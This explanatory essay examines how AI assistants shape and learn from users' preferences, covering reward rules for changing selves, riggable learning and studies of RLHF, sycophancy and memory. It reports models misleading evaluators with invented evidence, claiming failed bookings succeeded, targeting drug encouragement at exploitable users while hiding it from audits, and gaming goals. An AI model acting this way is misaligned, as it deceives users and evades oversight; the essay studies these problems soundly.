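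No policy is best by both Bobs' standards. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have. Someone has to decide which Bob's preferences the assistant should serve.

### Letting the present or final self decide

To write the rules down, let R(θ, t) be the score that a user in state θ gives to what happens at step t. Over the n steps of the interaction, the user moves from state θ₀ to state θₙ. The sign Σ means the sum of the scores over all steps.

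Real-time reward scores each step by the state the user is in at that step:

Σ R(θₜ, t)

This approach treats the person living through a moment as the right judge of it, so the ordinary Bob scores only the first piece of conspiracy content, at −100, and the believing Bob scores each later piece at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, pushing the content breaks even after two steps, is 100 ahead after three and 800 ahead after ten. An assistant that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him.

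A defender of this rule could reply that Bob is better off in total, because if the ordinary Bob minded enough to outweigh years of enjoyment, he would have given the content a much lower score. Carroll and colleagues answer that the believing Bob could then raise his own score to outweigh the lower one, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in this way forever.

In another example, real-time reward favours influence that neither the user's original self nor her changed self wants. Her original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while her changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Inaction earns 15 over three steps. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her changed self gives both actions higher scores.

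Final reward lets the user's last state judge the whole interaction:

Σ R(θₙ, t)

People often judge events better in hindsight, which is the attraction of this rule. However, it gives earlier selves no say, so the assistant can choose its own judge. A single push is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because the converted Bob looks back on that push and scores it at +100. (Training on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this rule.)

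### Keeping to earlier preferences

Initial reward uses the user's starting state throughout:

Σ R(θ₀, t)

An assistant scored only by the preferences a user had when the developer recorded them can still gain from influencing him. This rule protects Bob if he isn't a conspiracy theorist at that point. But if he already is one, the assistant scores best by keeping him one, and it would try to win him back if he lost interest by chance.

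An assistant that serves a user's current preferences can lock them in. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically updating the record of his preferences may not help, because once his preferences are locked in, he may just ask for more of the same.

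Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. By his original preferences, the assistant should get him writing and keep him at it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 at every step, but initial reward doesn't count those scores.

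Natural-shift reward allows for the ways people change by themselves. It judges each step by the states the user might have been in had the assistant done nothing:

Σ P₀(θ, t) × R(θ, t), added up over all steps and states

P₀(θ, t) is the probability that the user would have been in state θ at step t without the assistant. Using this probability avoids holding her forever to what she wanted at the start. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so it still pushes him into poetry. The rule also gives the assistant no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than she would have reached alone.

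Constrained real-time reward rules out influence altogether. The assistant maximises Σ R(θₜ, t), but only through policies that let the user's reward function develop exactly as it would have without the assistant. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. An assistant that followed this rule strictly might not be able to tell the user who pays the congestion charge, since a true answer could change what the user wants.

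### Why a shorter horizon does not remove the problem

An assistant that considers only the next step can't plan to change a user for later gain. Under myopic reward, the assistant chooses each action for its immediate score, R(θₜ, t), and ignores everything afterwards. The ordinary Bob is safe under this rule, because the first push lowers the immediate score by 100 and the assistant ignores the gains that would follow.

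Carroll and colleagues describe how a system's horizon, or how far ahead it plans, affects its influence on users. A short horizon is safer because the system can't carry out a slow campaign of influence and has less time to make up any reward it loses while changing someone. They also proved that, in simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be reversed, real-time reward always favours influence over a long enough horizon if the changed user would give higher scores on average than the unchanged one.

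The third effect works the other way, because a short horizon can hide the harm of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the platform later. A system that optimizes only one step ahead accounts for just the click, while one with a longer horizon may stick to real news. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A chatbot can also benefit from flattery within a single answer, without any long-term plan.

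It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it based each choice on a prediction of how long the viewer would watch during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the behaviour it produces, and the predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans far ahead.

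### Choosing one self or requiring agreement

Privileged reward uses a single state, θ*, that the designer considers the right one:

Σ R(θ*, t)

This works well if the designer chooses well, but the model provides no basis for the choice. It can also backfire in the same way as initial reward. If the designer decides that the ambitious Derek is the real one, the assistant makes him a poet, and he becomes the unhappy Derek.

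The eighth rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, avoids choosing between selves. A policy is acceptable only if every state the user could reach would score it at least as highly as doing nothing:

Σ R(θ, t) under the policy ≥ Σ R(θ, t) under inaction, for every θ

The assistant chooses an acceptable policy only if no other acceptable policy would be better for some of the user's present and possible future selves and worse for none. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may therefore encourage either career.

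The rule requires approval from every self the user could become, rather than only from the user before and after the change. It is very cautious, because any one of these selves can block an action. Kanwal and Tran object that it would often recommend doing nothing in practice.

Here is what each rule favours in three of the examples, with Bob starting as his ordinary self and the clickbait system planning no more than two steps ahead:

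| Rule | Bob and conspiracy content | Derek and poetry | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Converts him, given more than two steps | Leaves him alone | Shows it only on the last step |
| Final | Converts him | Pushes him until just before the end | Shows news |
| Initial | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows it |
| Natural-shift | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows it |
| Constrained | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
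| Myopic | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Shows it |
| Privileged | Depends on the Bob chosen | Depends on the Derek chosen | Depends on the user chosen |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Final reward gives an especially strange result for Derek. The assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he becomes ambitious again and approves of the years he hated while he was unhappy.

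Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD look best in the table, but most of the influence available in its examples is bad, which favors cautious rules like these. Both would do worse on examples where influence is often good, such as tutoring and therapy.

### Why the model can't separate correction from conversion

Suppose Bob believes in chemtrails. When an assistant first shows him evidence against them, he hates it and scores it at −100. The evidence changes his mind, and he then scores each further piece at +100. If the assistant stops showing him evidence, he returns to his old belief.

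This example is mathematically the same as the previous one, so the first column of the table doesn't change. Real-time and final reward favour correcting Bob, just as they favoured converting him. Most of the other rules favour leaving him alone, which protected him in the first story but leaves him with a false belief in the second. Privileged reward can give different results in the two stories, but only if the designer has already decided whether Bob is right before or after the change in each.

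Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more. Her case has the same structure as Bob's, yet many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to identify the right behaviour from the mathematics alone.

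The model combines the user's beliefs, emotions and values in a single state, θ, so it can't represent the difference between learning that a theory is false and coming to care about different things. Carroll and colleagues combined them for a practical reason. Current methods for inferring people's wants from their behaviour already mix them up, and might conclude, for example, that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

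They don't think this is ideal. In an appendix, they write that it seems strange to treat a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function. They also mention that an assistant could judge events as the user would if her beliefs were correct, but this isn't one of their eight rules.

### Serving informed preferences

That suggestion leads to informed preferences, which combine accurate beliefs with the user's own value weights. If the assistant may have altered her weights, the obvious repair is to use the ones she had before the conversation. Her informed view of the charge is then

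Σ w₀b*

where w₀ is the weight she originally gave each consideration and b* is the effect the charge would really have on it.

She originally gave clean air a weight of 3 and poorer drivers a weight of 5. The charge helps clean air by 2 points and hurts poorer drivers by 2 points, so under those weights it scores −4, or +1 if exemptions halve the harm. The table shows four ways she might have come to support the charge.

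| What happened | Her original view | Her current view | Earlier weights, accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant told her about real exemptions | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| The assistant invented the exemptions | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| The assistant shifted her weights, and there are no exemptions | −4 | +1 | −4 |
| The assistant shifted her weights, and there are exemptions that nobody mentioned | −4 | +1 | +1 |

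Her original and current views are the same in every row, so a rule based on only one of them would produce the same letter all four times. Informed preferences distinguish the correction in the first row from the invention in the second and the reshaping in the third. In the fourth row, the letter supports the charge because her original values would have led her to support it if she had known about the exemptions. That seems the right letter to send, even though the assistant changed her mind improperly.

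This is a modest version of an old idea. In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging things as an omniscient ideal observer would. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested serving what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No one can consult such a person about what to put in a letter, but for the congestion charge, the assistant needs only the few facts that matter to the decision.

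The assistant does need to know how the user weighs different considerations, and it can't safely infer this from what she does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that the same behaviour fits very different combinations of wants and mistakes. Even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that someone is systematically choosing what she likes least. The assistant would have to ask the user which considerations matter to her and how much, preferably before it says anything about the charge.

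### When her values have really changed

Suppose there are no exemptions, and the user doesn't talk to the assistant about the charge for a year. During that year she nurses a neighbour with a lung disease. She already knew the medical facts, but she comes to care much more about clean air, and its weight rises from 3 to 6. The charge now scores 12 − 10 = +2 by her values. An assistant that still used her earlier weights would score it at −4 and write a letter against it. This would be lock-in again, because the assistant would be combining her current beliefs with her values from a year ago.

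The assistant could instead use the weights she would have had without its influence. This keeps the change that came from nursing her neighbour and discards any that came from the assistant. But it has the same weakness as natural-shift reward, because it would also discard a change she made after asking the assistant to help her think carefully about what mattered to her.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks a similar question about moral judgements that differ from one occasion to the next, and argues that which judgements an AI should follow depends on why they changed. Later judgements should count if they reflect well-formed preferences, and an AI that misses such changes will lose its user's trust. If people have not deliberated over all the information in front of them, there is a case for ignoring the change.

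A simpler test for some changes is to wait, since the shift towards personal values in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had faded by the next dilemma. If the user's letter isn't due until Friday, the assistant could ask about her weights again the next morning and disregard any shift that has disappeared. The assistant could still have caused any shift that remains.

Assistants that remember their users could cause lock-in more gradually. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose circumstances keep changing, so that the values that suit them change too. At each step, a person's values move part of the way towards the ones that suit the new circumstances. Her assistant also pulls her back towards its picture of what she values, which it updates only gradually. In the long run, her values lag behind by

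(α + λ) / (λw) × the drift in one step

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture of her, and w is how fast she adapts. Tomašev and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and w to 0.05 in most of their simulations. With those values, she is 20 steps behind with no pull, 40 steps behind with a pull of 0.1, and 120 steps behind with a pull of 0.5.

The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them equals the drift in one step divided by λ, or 10 steps' worth of drift, however strong the pull. So the assistant seems to fit her equally well whether or not it is holding her back, and in the model people keep using an assistant that fits them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one simulation where circumstances changed suddenly and drastically, a population with weak assistants recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants stayed badly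 adapted and kept using their assistants.

The model shows how lock-in could happen, but not whether it does. Tomašev and colleagues assume that assistants pull people towards their past values, and they use no data on real users. The idea that some values best suit the circumstances is also hard to apply to a question like how much to mind a burden on poorer drivers.

Faster updating helps in the model. With a pull of 0.1, raising the update rate λ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the person 24 steps behind instead of 40. But the model's assistants only pull people back towards their own past preferences. If an assistant pushed its user towards clean air and then quickly updated its estimate of her preferences, it would be tracking the effects of its own influence.

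### Who decides what is accurate

Serving a user's informed preferences also gives the assistant power to decide what counts as a fact. It can check the city's records to find out whether there are exemptions, but it has to rely on a forecast for a new charge's effect on air quality. Suppose there are no exemptions, the city expects the air to improve by 2 points, and a university team expects 4. With the user's original weights, the charge scores 6 − 10 = −4 on the city's forecast and 12 − 10 = +2 on the university's, so the letter she sends would depend on which forecast the assistant believed.

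An assistant biased towards the charge could adopt the higher forecast and write a letter supporting the charge on behalf of a user who opposes it, without having to persuade her of anything. She can disagree with an assistant that argues with her, but if it silently replaces her beliefs with its own, she may never learn that they disagreed.

Using a user's informed preferences to decide what to tell her would be safer than using them to decide what to write. If she asks for a letter against the charge because of its effect on poorer drivers, the assistant can tell her about the exemptions and ask whether she still wants to oppose it. If the forecasts differ, it can tell her that too. If it spent the last conversation on clean air, it can set out what poorer drivers would pay before writing. It then writes the letter she asks for.

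The assistant therefore follows her current preferences, which may still reflect some of its influence. But she has had a chance to correct for any error or omission it has detected, and she can also correct the assistant. The approach does little about influence the assistant hasn't detected. It also takes time, so it suits a letter to the city better than the hundreds of small choices an assistant makes without asking.

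### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran would rather limit how an assistant may change a person than settle on one version of her preferences to satisfy. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, they give beliefs and preferences separate places in their model, so it can represent the difference between correcting Bob and converting him. The assistant still tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

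- Inner coherence limits how far it may set her short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she may regret the outcome when she looks back at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast it may move her preferences compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids it to make her factual errors worse, on average, where those errors affect her preferences.
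- Empowerment under uncertainty tells it to keep her options open when it isn't sure what she wants.

The constraints cover some of one another's weaknesses. If the assistant has thoroughly changed a user's values, she may regret nothing, so the change would pass reflective endorsement, but it could still break the limit on influence. Telling her about real exemptions reduces her factual errors, while inventing exemptions adds to them. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, so it doesn't permit the assistant to correct her morals. It does allow the assistant to leave an existing false belief alone.

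The limit on influence restricts lasting changes most, including good ones that the person has thought about for months, because Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between the person's preferences and the baseline at every step. Suppose the assistant moves the user's weights from 3 and 5 to 4.5 and 4, a total distance of 2.5. If each step is a week and the change lasts ten weeks, it uses up 25 points of the allowance. A shift four times as large that faded after a week would use up only 10.

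Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave some important choices open, such as the size of the allowance and the baseline. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor rather than no help. They also accept that a no-assistant baseline is unsuitable when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence, since leaving her on it could do more harm than influencing her. But they think systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, so a personal assistant that keeps information about its user for years would need tighter limits than a tool she uses once.

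### Following the norms of an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences can't be the target for a general-purpose assistant because they change and depend on context. Developers should instead, they say, align it with the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that involves. Systems with other jobs would have other standards, and a tutor's might allow more influence than a translator's.

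We already judge human helpers this way. A good speechwriter drafting a councillor's speech on the congestion charge writes the speech he asks for, warns him if a figure is wrong, and doesn't use the job to promote her own views. She does this without working out which of his past and future selves has the most authority. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

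Role norms also let us answer the two questions about the user's letter separately. One norm can cover the conversation, for instance that the assistant shouldn't campaign or leave a misleading impression. Another can cover the letter, such as that it should say what she now wants to say, after the assistant has told her anything that might change her mind. An assistant that broke the first norm could make up for it without overruling her, by admitting what it did, giving her the missing side of the argument and asking again what she wants to say.

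The obvious objection is that people disagree about what a good assistant does. Some would want it to challenge a user's false beliefs without being asked, and others would find that intrusive. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic currently write the standards for their own assistants, which falls short of the agreement Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Assistants may also have helped form the opinions that long-time users bring to the negotiation.

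Even so, general norms may be easier to agree on than individual cases. Supporters and opponents of the congestion charge would disagree about what the user's letter should say. But they could agree in advance that an assistant should disclose the exemptions whichever side that helps, because neither group knows which side the next hidden fact will favour.

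## What an assistant learns from users it has already influenced

To warn the congestion-charge user about facts that might change her mind, the assistant has to know what matters to her. It can ask, but it will often infer her values from the answers she approves of, the suggestions she accepts and what she has said before. If it focused on clean air in earlier conversations, it may have influenced all of this evidence. Developers face the same problem on a larger scale when they train a new model on ratings from people who have been using the old one.

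### How persuasion weakens approval as evidence

Suppose the assistant leans towards clean air and wants to know whether the user already shared that slant when she arrived. It starts at even odds and gives her an answer that supports the charge for the sake of clean air. A user who shares the slant approves of this answer with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't approves with probability 0.3. She approves. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she shares the slant is now

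0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

But suppose the answer is so persuasive that even a user who arrived without the slant approves with probability 0.8. Her approval then supports only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

An assistant that ignores its own influence still uses 0.3, so it is 75% sure that she shares its slant. Repetition makes the error worse. If she approves of five such answers and the assistant counts each approval as separate evidence, it becomes more than 99% sure. An assistant that allowed for its influence would be 64% sure.

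The developer can make the same mistake about a whole population. If half of all users share the slant, 60% will approve of an unpersuasive answer and 85% will approve of the persuasive one. A developer who sees 85% approval and still assumes that users without the slant approve 30% of the time will calculate that 92% of users share the slant.

An assistant that allows for its influence is no longer overconfident, but it doesn't recover the lost information. At 53%, it knows hardly more about her than it did before she answered. It also has to know how persuasive it is, and it can't learn that from the approval rate, because 85% approval could result from strong persuasion of a divided public or from no persuasion of a public that mostly agreed already.

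All of this concerns the values she had before the conversation. If the conversation changed what she cares about, her approval may be a good guide to her present values, but the assistant must again decide whether to serve her earlier preferences or her present ones.

### When a system can steer what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that act while still learning what to aim for. In its running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is much easier for the child to succeed at, with a score of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

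A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can change what it should expect to conclude. Suppose a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. The child's process is uninfluenceable if its parents always agree, because asking either one reveals what they both think.

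In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't change the odds, since it has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this process unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career.

The assistant that ignores its own influence has a riggable process, as its average conclusion shows:

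| | Chance she approves | Belief if she approves | Belief if she disapproves | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | 60% | 75% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Persuasion, allowed for | 85% | 53% | 33% | 50% |
| Persuasion, ignored | 85% | 75% | 12.5% | 66% |

Before she answers, the assistant has no evidence either way, so its average belief should stay at 50%. In the last row it rises to 66%, which means the assistant can become more confident that users share its slant just by being more persuasive. If it also scores better with users who share the slant, because they are easier to please, it has an incentive to influence users.

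Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child on a small grid to show what can go wrong. The child could walk to some money (for a banker), to a stethoscope (for a doctor) or to either parent, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the child went straight for the money without asking them, because it counted half of the banker's reward as long as it stayed undecided. It scored 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by its parents' standard. When it knew that its mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, needlessly losing 0.4, because only a spoken answer counted.

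A chat assistant could avoid questions for the same reason. If a user who minds the cost to poorer drivers is harder to satisfy, an assistant with a riggable learning process does better by never asking whether she minds.

Making the learning process unriggable isn't enough, either. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is supposed to win with whichever side it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals. Then it scores when its opponent wins. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the system will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

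A chat assistant would be unriggable if no way of running the conversation could shift its estimate of a user's values in a direction it could predict. It would have to know how much each framing raises her approval and discount her answers accordingly. It could still choose what to ask about, much as the child chooses which parent to ask. The same person may express different priorities when asked about children's lungs than when asked about night-shift cleaners.

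To be uninfluenceable, the assistant would have to estimate something the conversation can't change, such as the value weights the user had when she arrived. Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to build such a target. If a system is told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it could write the goal in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the system on. For the congestion-charge user, the equivalent target is the no-assistant baseline, meaning the value weights she would have had without the assistant.

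Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable. If the process can't be rigged, a user may therefore be unable to correct the assistant after she changes her mind for good reasons. An assistant with an uninfluenceable process can also still persuade her. The process removes one incentive to do so, but an assistant that developers reward for approval still has another.

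### What training on approval teaches a model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave the first strong evidence that ordinary training has this effect on people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on people's judgements, to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

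After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more accurate. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model had learned to write code that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Nobody had set out to train a misleading model. The rise from 41% to 65% is a milder version of the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 in the Bayesian example, since undeserved approval becomes easier to get in both cases.

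*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model learned to say that it had booked a flight when the booking had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. Another learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else, so an audit of average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

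The obvious safeguards helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. When another model filtered bad conversations out of the booking data, the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips. The users were simulated and designed to be exploitable, and both 2024 studies used models far weaker than today's. The studies show that training on approval can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does in current assistants.

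More recent evidence suggests that human raters favor agreement less than people often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sycophancy in three large collections of human ratings. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or challenge. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference involved valid claims, where agreeing was right.

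The exceptions matter here because some involve moral questions. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. So what a model learns from approval depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and how.

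Developers can also have another model do the rating, which avoids influencing human raters but can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. Training a small model on criteria that stressed such values, instead of their opposites, raised its rate of inappropriate agreement from 36.9% to 39.9%. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to cause problems, and 20 random values had no consistent effect.

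Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions and recorded their positions before and after. The researchers trained a small model on conspiracy websites, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and the second stage made it more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. They then trained it to prefer arguments that had changed readers' minds more over less effective arguments for the same claim. This added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. GPT-4's texts moved people no more than a neutral text did.

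This result doesn't fit well with the idea that any training on human reactions makes a model manipulative. But it comes from one small model and written texts, and a model that had already learned from persuasive arguments may have had little to gain from more of the same data. Wen and colleagues also measured a different outcome, whether people under time pressure could spot a mistake.

### When memory carries a view forward

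Many assistants now keep a profile of their user or notes from past conversations. If these records include what the user valued before the assistant influenced her, they could help it interpret later evidence about her values that its influence has affected, but they could also preserve that influence.

A user profile can immediately make an assistant more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a message that invited undue agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so the figures measure the models' sensitivity to profiles, not how often real users meet the problem. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links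 memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was bad at building profiles.

Pressure within a conversation has a similar effect. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), simulated users kept challenging models over ten turns, and the models increasingly favored what the user wanted at that moment over the user's long-term goal. An assistant that behaved this way would give in to Alice if she kept requesting the fast food she had asked it to refuse her.

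An agreeable assistant can distort what it learns about a user's values even if it doesn't push a view of its own. Suppose a user says, half seriously, that clean air probably matters more than anything else. The assistant agrees warmly, which leads her to repeat the claim with more confidence, and the assistant counts the second remark as further evidence of what she values.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens when an assistant saves a user's questionable claim in its notes. In each of their 1,600 tasks, a simulated user made such a claim in one chat. The assistant then answered questions in a new chat, where it could see its notes but not the earlier conversation. For example, one user said that throwing belongings away is never right and that people should catalogue everything under a system called Sentimental Archiving. The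 assistant noted this as a preference. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the system, the assistant wrote one that instructed the client to catalogue every item.

Across 16 models and two agent programs, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Some of this gap could arise because assistants save claims they were already likely to rely on. But the gap was still 28 points between runs of the same task.

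The assistant also changed what the user had said when it wrote its notes. In 38.8% of runs, it recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance as a settled preference or a fact. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user.

Newer models failed much less often. In one of the two programs, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But a saved claim more than doubled the failure rate among the newest models in the test, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

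Mao and colleagues tested claims that users brought to the conversation, so their results don't directly show what happens to opinions that the assistant helped to form. But the same process would work just as well on those opinions. Ten minutes after a conversation about clean air, a user might say that air quality matters most to her, and the assistant writes "prioritises air quality over costs to drivers". By the evening she may be weighing the two as she usually does, but the note remains, with no record that the assistant spent the conversation talking about air. When the city proposes the parking levy, the assistant relies on the note and drafts a letter in favour.

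A user could tell the assistant that she didn't mean a claim it had saved, but that may not be enough. In tests on one model, taking back the claim in conversation cut failures from 36.3% to 33.6% in one of the two programs. Asking the assistant to correct its note of the claim cut them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified cut them to 27.8%. Firmly telling it not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting the notes afterwards.

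### Value judgements in real conversations

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users or set tasks, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, they had models read the conversations. One model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

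They looked for three kinds of harm: false beliefs, actions that don't fit the user's values, and "value judgment distortion", their term for value judgments that aren't authentic to the person's own values. In their example, someone cares about a forest and knows the facts about it, but an assistant subtly pressures them to think that economic needs should override environmental protection. This is close to the second history of the congestion charge.

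A transcript seldom shows what someone's authentic values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, they measured how far the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for its opinion. In a moderate case, she treats it as the judge of right and wrong, perhaps by asking whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she relies on it systematically and may say that she trusts no other moral guidance.

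The potential for severely distorted value judgements was rare, appearing in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In conversations involving value judgements, users had nearly always asked for the verdict, often on whether a partner was treating them badly, and they rarely disputed it.

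In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations did overall. The share was also above average where there were signs that a user had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had been distorted, probably because those signs often included regret. Low ratings therefore served as a warning mainly when the user had already noticed the problem, which is when an assistant least needs one.

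These ratings don't prove that people prefer to hand over their judgement. Only some users leave ratings, they rate a whole conversation at once, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Training on feedback also needn't amplify the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will prefer, on 360 invented conversations. Claude's users seemed to prefer disempowering replies, but choosing the answers this model scored highest made such replies neither much more nor much less common.

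The study provides very little evidence about lasting change. In the December sample, the researchers found no case where a user's value judgements had been distorted, but they could have found one only if the user had said so in the same conversation. They would have missed anyone whose values had shifted without her noticing. They also couldn't connect one user's transcripts, so they couldn't compare what she cared about in her first week with what mattered to her in her tenth. Potentially harmful conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

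Only studies that follow the same people over time can fill this gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports effects that emerged over three weeks of use but leaves open whether they would grow or level off over months.

### Ways to get cleaner evidence

The most direct remedy is to record what the user values before the assistant says anything about the topic. Researchers routinely do this to measure influence, as Dalmiere and colleagues did with their participants' political positions, but not to guide an assistant. The closest test of learning this way is in Armstrong and colleagues' grid, where one version of the child always used the answer its mother would give if it walked straight over and asked her. It outperformed the ordinary learner whenever the two behaved differently, partly because the researchers treated the mother's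 answer as the correct one.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested two sources of information about users. For five days, 992 participants asked a model for advice. Some used a model that drew on their past conversations, others used one that drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand, and the rest used one without personalisation. Several things changed over the five days mainly because people kept using the model, whichever version they had. This shows why a record made beforehand isn't enough, since repeated use alone might explain why a user's later answers differ from their survey. The study doesn't show which source gives a truer picture of someone's values.

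Held-out comparison groups can separate these causes. Suppose the developer shows a random group of users a plain version of the answer about clean air, one that persuades nobody, and 60% approve. This implies that half of all users already share the slant. The developer can then detect the persuasive version's influence from its 85% approval, because users who arrived without the slant must be approving 80% of the time. Experiments on persuasion depend on such groups, but none of these studies used one to correct what an assistant infers about its users. A comparison group also measures only the average. The developer would know how far to discount approval, but would still be only 53% sure that any one user who approved of the persuasive version arrived with the slant.

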